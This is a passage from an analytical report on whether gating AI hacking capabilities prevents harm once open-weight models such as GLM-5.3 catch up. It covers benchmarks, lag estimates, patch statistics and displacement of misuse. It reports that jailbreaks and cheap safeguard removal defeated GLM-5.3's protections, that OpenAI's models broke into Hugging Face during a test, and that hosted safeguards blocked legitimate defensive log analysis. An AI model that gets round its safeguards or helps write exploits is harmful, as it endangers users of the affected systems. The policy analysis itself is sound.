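The best measurements are of hacking, where open-weight models improved quickly during 2026. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

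Z.ai followed it with GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted in April. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, relays the scores:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
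|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 |
| Hijacking open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a separate trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

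The safeguards on GLM-5.3 were weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

GLM-5.3 is still only a partial substitute for the best restricted models. On the V8 test, Mythos 5 wrote 132 complete exploits and Opus 4.8, which answers Claude Fable 5's flagged requests, wrote two. If the test conditions were comparable, GLM-5.3 is much better than Opus 4.8 but less than half as successful as Fable's own weights would be without safeguards. An attacker who switches from Fable to GLM-5.3 would therefore lose some ability, but much less than one who accepts Fable's fallback.

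Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in emphasising the dangers of a free one. Outside testing supports its general conclusion. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models.

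Cost keeps some people from using these models. The blogger jyn estimates that running the smaller GLM-5.3-flash at home requires hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. That would deter a curious teenager but probably not a criminal group. When jyn wrote in September, people could already download versions with the refusals removed.

### How long a gate matters

Withholding a new capability can keep it scarce only until open models catch up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates this lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

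The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from longer simulated attacks. One was a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. They also lacked active defenders, so neither figure measures success against a well-protected company.

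Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that open models' cyber lag was six to seven months in October. Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Estimates vary with the test used. *How far behind are open models?* found a general lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

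On Anthropic's two tests, the open model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview's jump by September. Epoch AI had found that Mythos Preview, a closed model, was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests, and a jump that large might be expected to lengthen open models' lag behind closed ones. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the jump.

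The effect on harm depends on how much the second share in the formula falls when an open model catches up. Suppose that a gate stops 90% of misuse attempts, spread evenly over a year. At first, 90% of the people it stops have no substitute, but this drops to 30% once a comparable open model appears:

| Lag | Harm prevented over the year |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 45% |
| 6 months | 54% |
| 10 months | 72% |

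In the second year, the same gate would prevent only 27%. A developer that keeps blocking a skill long after open models have matched it burdens users just as much for much less benefit. But each new model may have skills that no open model can match, and blocking those would be more useful until open models catch up.

### What defenders did with their head start

A delay can also reduce harm permanently if defenders use it to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. That was Anthropic's aim when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. (This head start came from restricting a whole model. The gates on Fable 5 then helped to preserve it.)

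Defenders found flaws very quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

There is more detail on open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. A dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains shows the position on 2 November:

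| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The counts go back to November 2025 and include flaws found by other Claude models. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside review, so some may be false alarms.

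Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of the possible flaws. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and that many confirmed ones are still waiting. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Patching fell further behind as the project continued. Anthropic's dashboard listed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches when the project was nearly five months old, around the time GLM-5.3 appeared (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Over roughly the next two months, Anthropic's models found about 57 more possible flaws for each additional patch.

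Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found problems with the data. Anthropic's public list of individual flaws showed only 202 fixes, fewer than half the number on the dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The backlog of serious flaws may therefore be smaller than the totals suggest. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

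The results were more encouraging at Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla could repair its own code, whereas Anthropic has to send open-source flaws to maintainers who are often volunteers. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, with a model that was already public. So the shortage of people to repair code may limit security more than a shortage of powerful models does.

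A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could do the same with published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. Users remain exposed until they install the update, and jyn points out that critical systems such as power grids often can't be updated quickly.

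The number of patches measures the benefit imperfectly, since one repair can matter more than hundreds of others. Mythos Preview found a flaw, now patched, in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank. The dashboard doesn't show whether criminals would have found it first.

### The costs of blocking legitimate work

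In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was investigating the break-in that OpenAI's models had carried out during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting real attack commands, which the safeguards on hosted models blocked. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

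The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model ready that they could run themselves, though it did not regard the experience as an argument against safeguards.

OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme. Such programmes can prevent this kind of lockout only if defenders join before an attack, because even a two-day wait for approval is long during a break-in. They also leave out some qualified people, such as testers who work alone.

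When malicious users can switch to a substitute, a cautious gate prevents less harm but still inconveniences as many well-meaning users. In the earlier example of Fable's safety margin, the classifiers inconvenienced at most 49 well-meaning users for each malicious session they stopped. If only 30% of the malicious users had no substitute, the classifiers would inconvenience at most about 163 well-meaning users for each malicious user who had to give up.

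If withholding a feature leads an attacker to switch to an open model, the next attack may be harder to detect, because the original developer can no longer monitor what the attacker does.

Withholding features could also create false confidence. A software company might postpone repairs because it believes that dangerous models are inaccessible, or a regulator might count every blocked request as a prevented attack. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, since their safeguards can fail too.

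### Reports of misuse moving elsewhere

Some evidence suggests that attackers look for substitutes for restricted models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Some had gotten the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. These posts are evidence of interest, but they don't show that anyone completed an attack or had first tried a restricted model.

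Other evidence suggests that substitutes are not good enough for everyone. Criminals still steal accounts for hosted models, though many may just want free computing power. Users of deepfake forums complained when Grok's moderation became stricter. They would have had little reason to complain if another tool worked as well for them.

Even a detailed investigation may not identify the tool an attacker used. When Hugging Face published its account, it had reconstructed the attack from thousands of recorded actions but did not know which model was responsible, or whether that model was open or hosted. Police records of fraud and sexual images would also not identify the model unless investigators could recover the offender's software or account history.

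### Weighing the arguments

The case for withholding a capability is strongest when it is new, dangerous and hard to get elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the V8 test, far above GLM-5.3's score. An attacker can't download anything equivalent, so blocking Astra's exploit-writing probably prevents more harm than blocking a skill that free models already have. A delay of several months also gives organisations time to fix their most important software, and Mozilla's results show that a well-staffed team can make use of that time.

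Withholding a feature can give defenders time, which is more valuable because defence is often slower than attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

However, the people who could do the most damage are also the most likely to find a substitute. Blocking may therefore hinder defenders most, since they obey the rules and need answers quickly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in the same article that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more, so giving defenders capable tools could have a large benefit. Open-source patching is also slow, so much of a delay can pass before most users are any safer.

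Restricting the strongest models to vetted users answers part of this objection. Although jyn thinks open models will soon make dangerous hacking widely available, jyn supports vetted access and opposes a blanket ban on models such as Mythos and Astra. Such a ban, jyn argues, would take away defenders' best tools just when they need them, and banning downloads of GLM-5.3-flash would only move the files to other sites. On this view, governments should put less effort into keeping models scarce and more into getting organisations to install security fixes.

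The most important missing figure is the share of blocked misusers who find a working substitute. A developer knows how many requests it blocked, but not what the people who made them did next. Researchers could get a partial answer by tracking abuse across several services before and after one of them adds a gate. If abuse falls on that service and rises by the same amount elsewhere, the gate has mostly moved the abuse. For hacking, investigators would need to record which models attackers used, and software makers would need to publish both how many flaws they have fixed and how quickly users install the patches.
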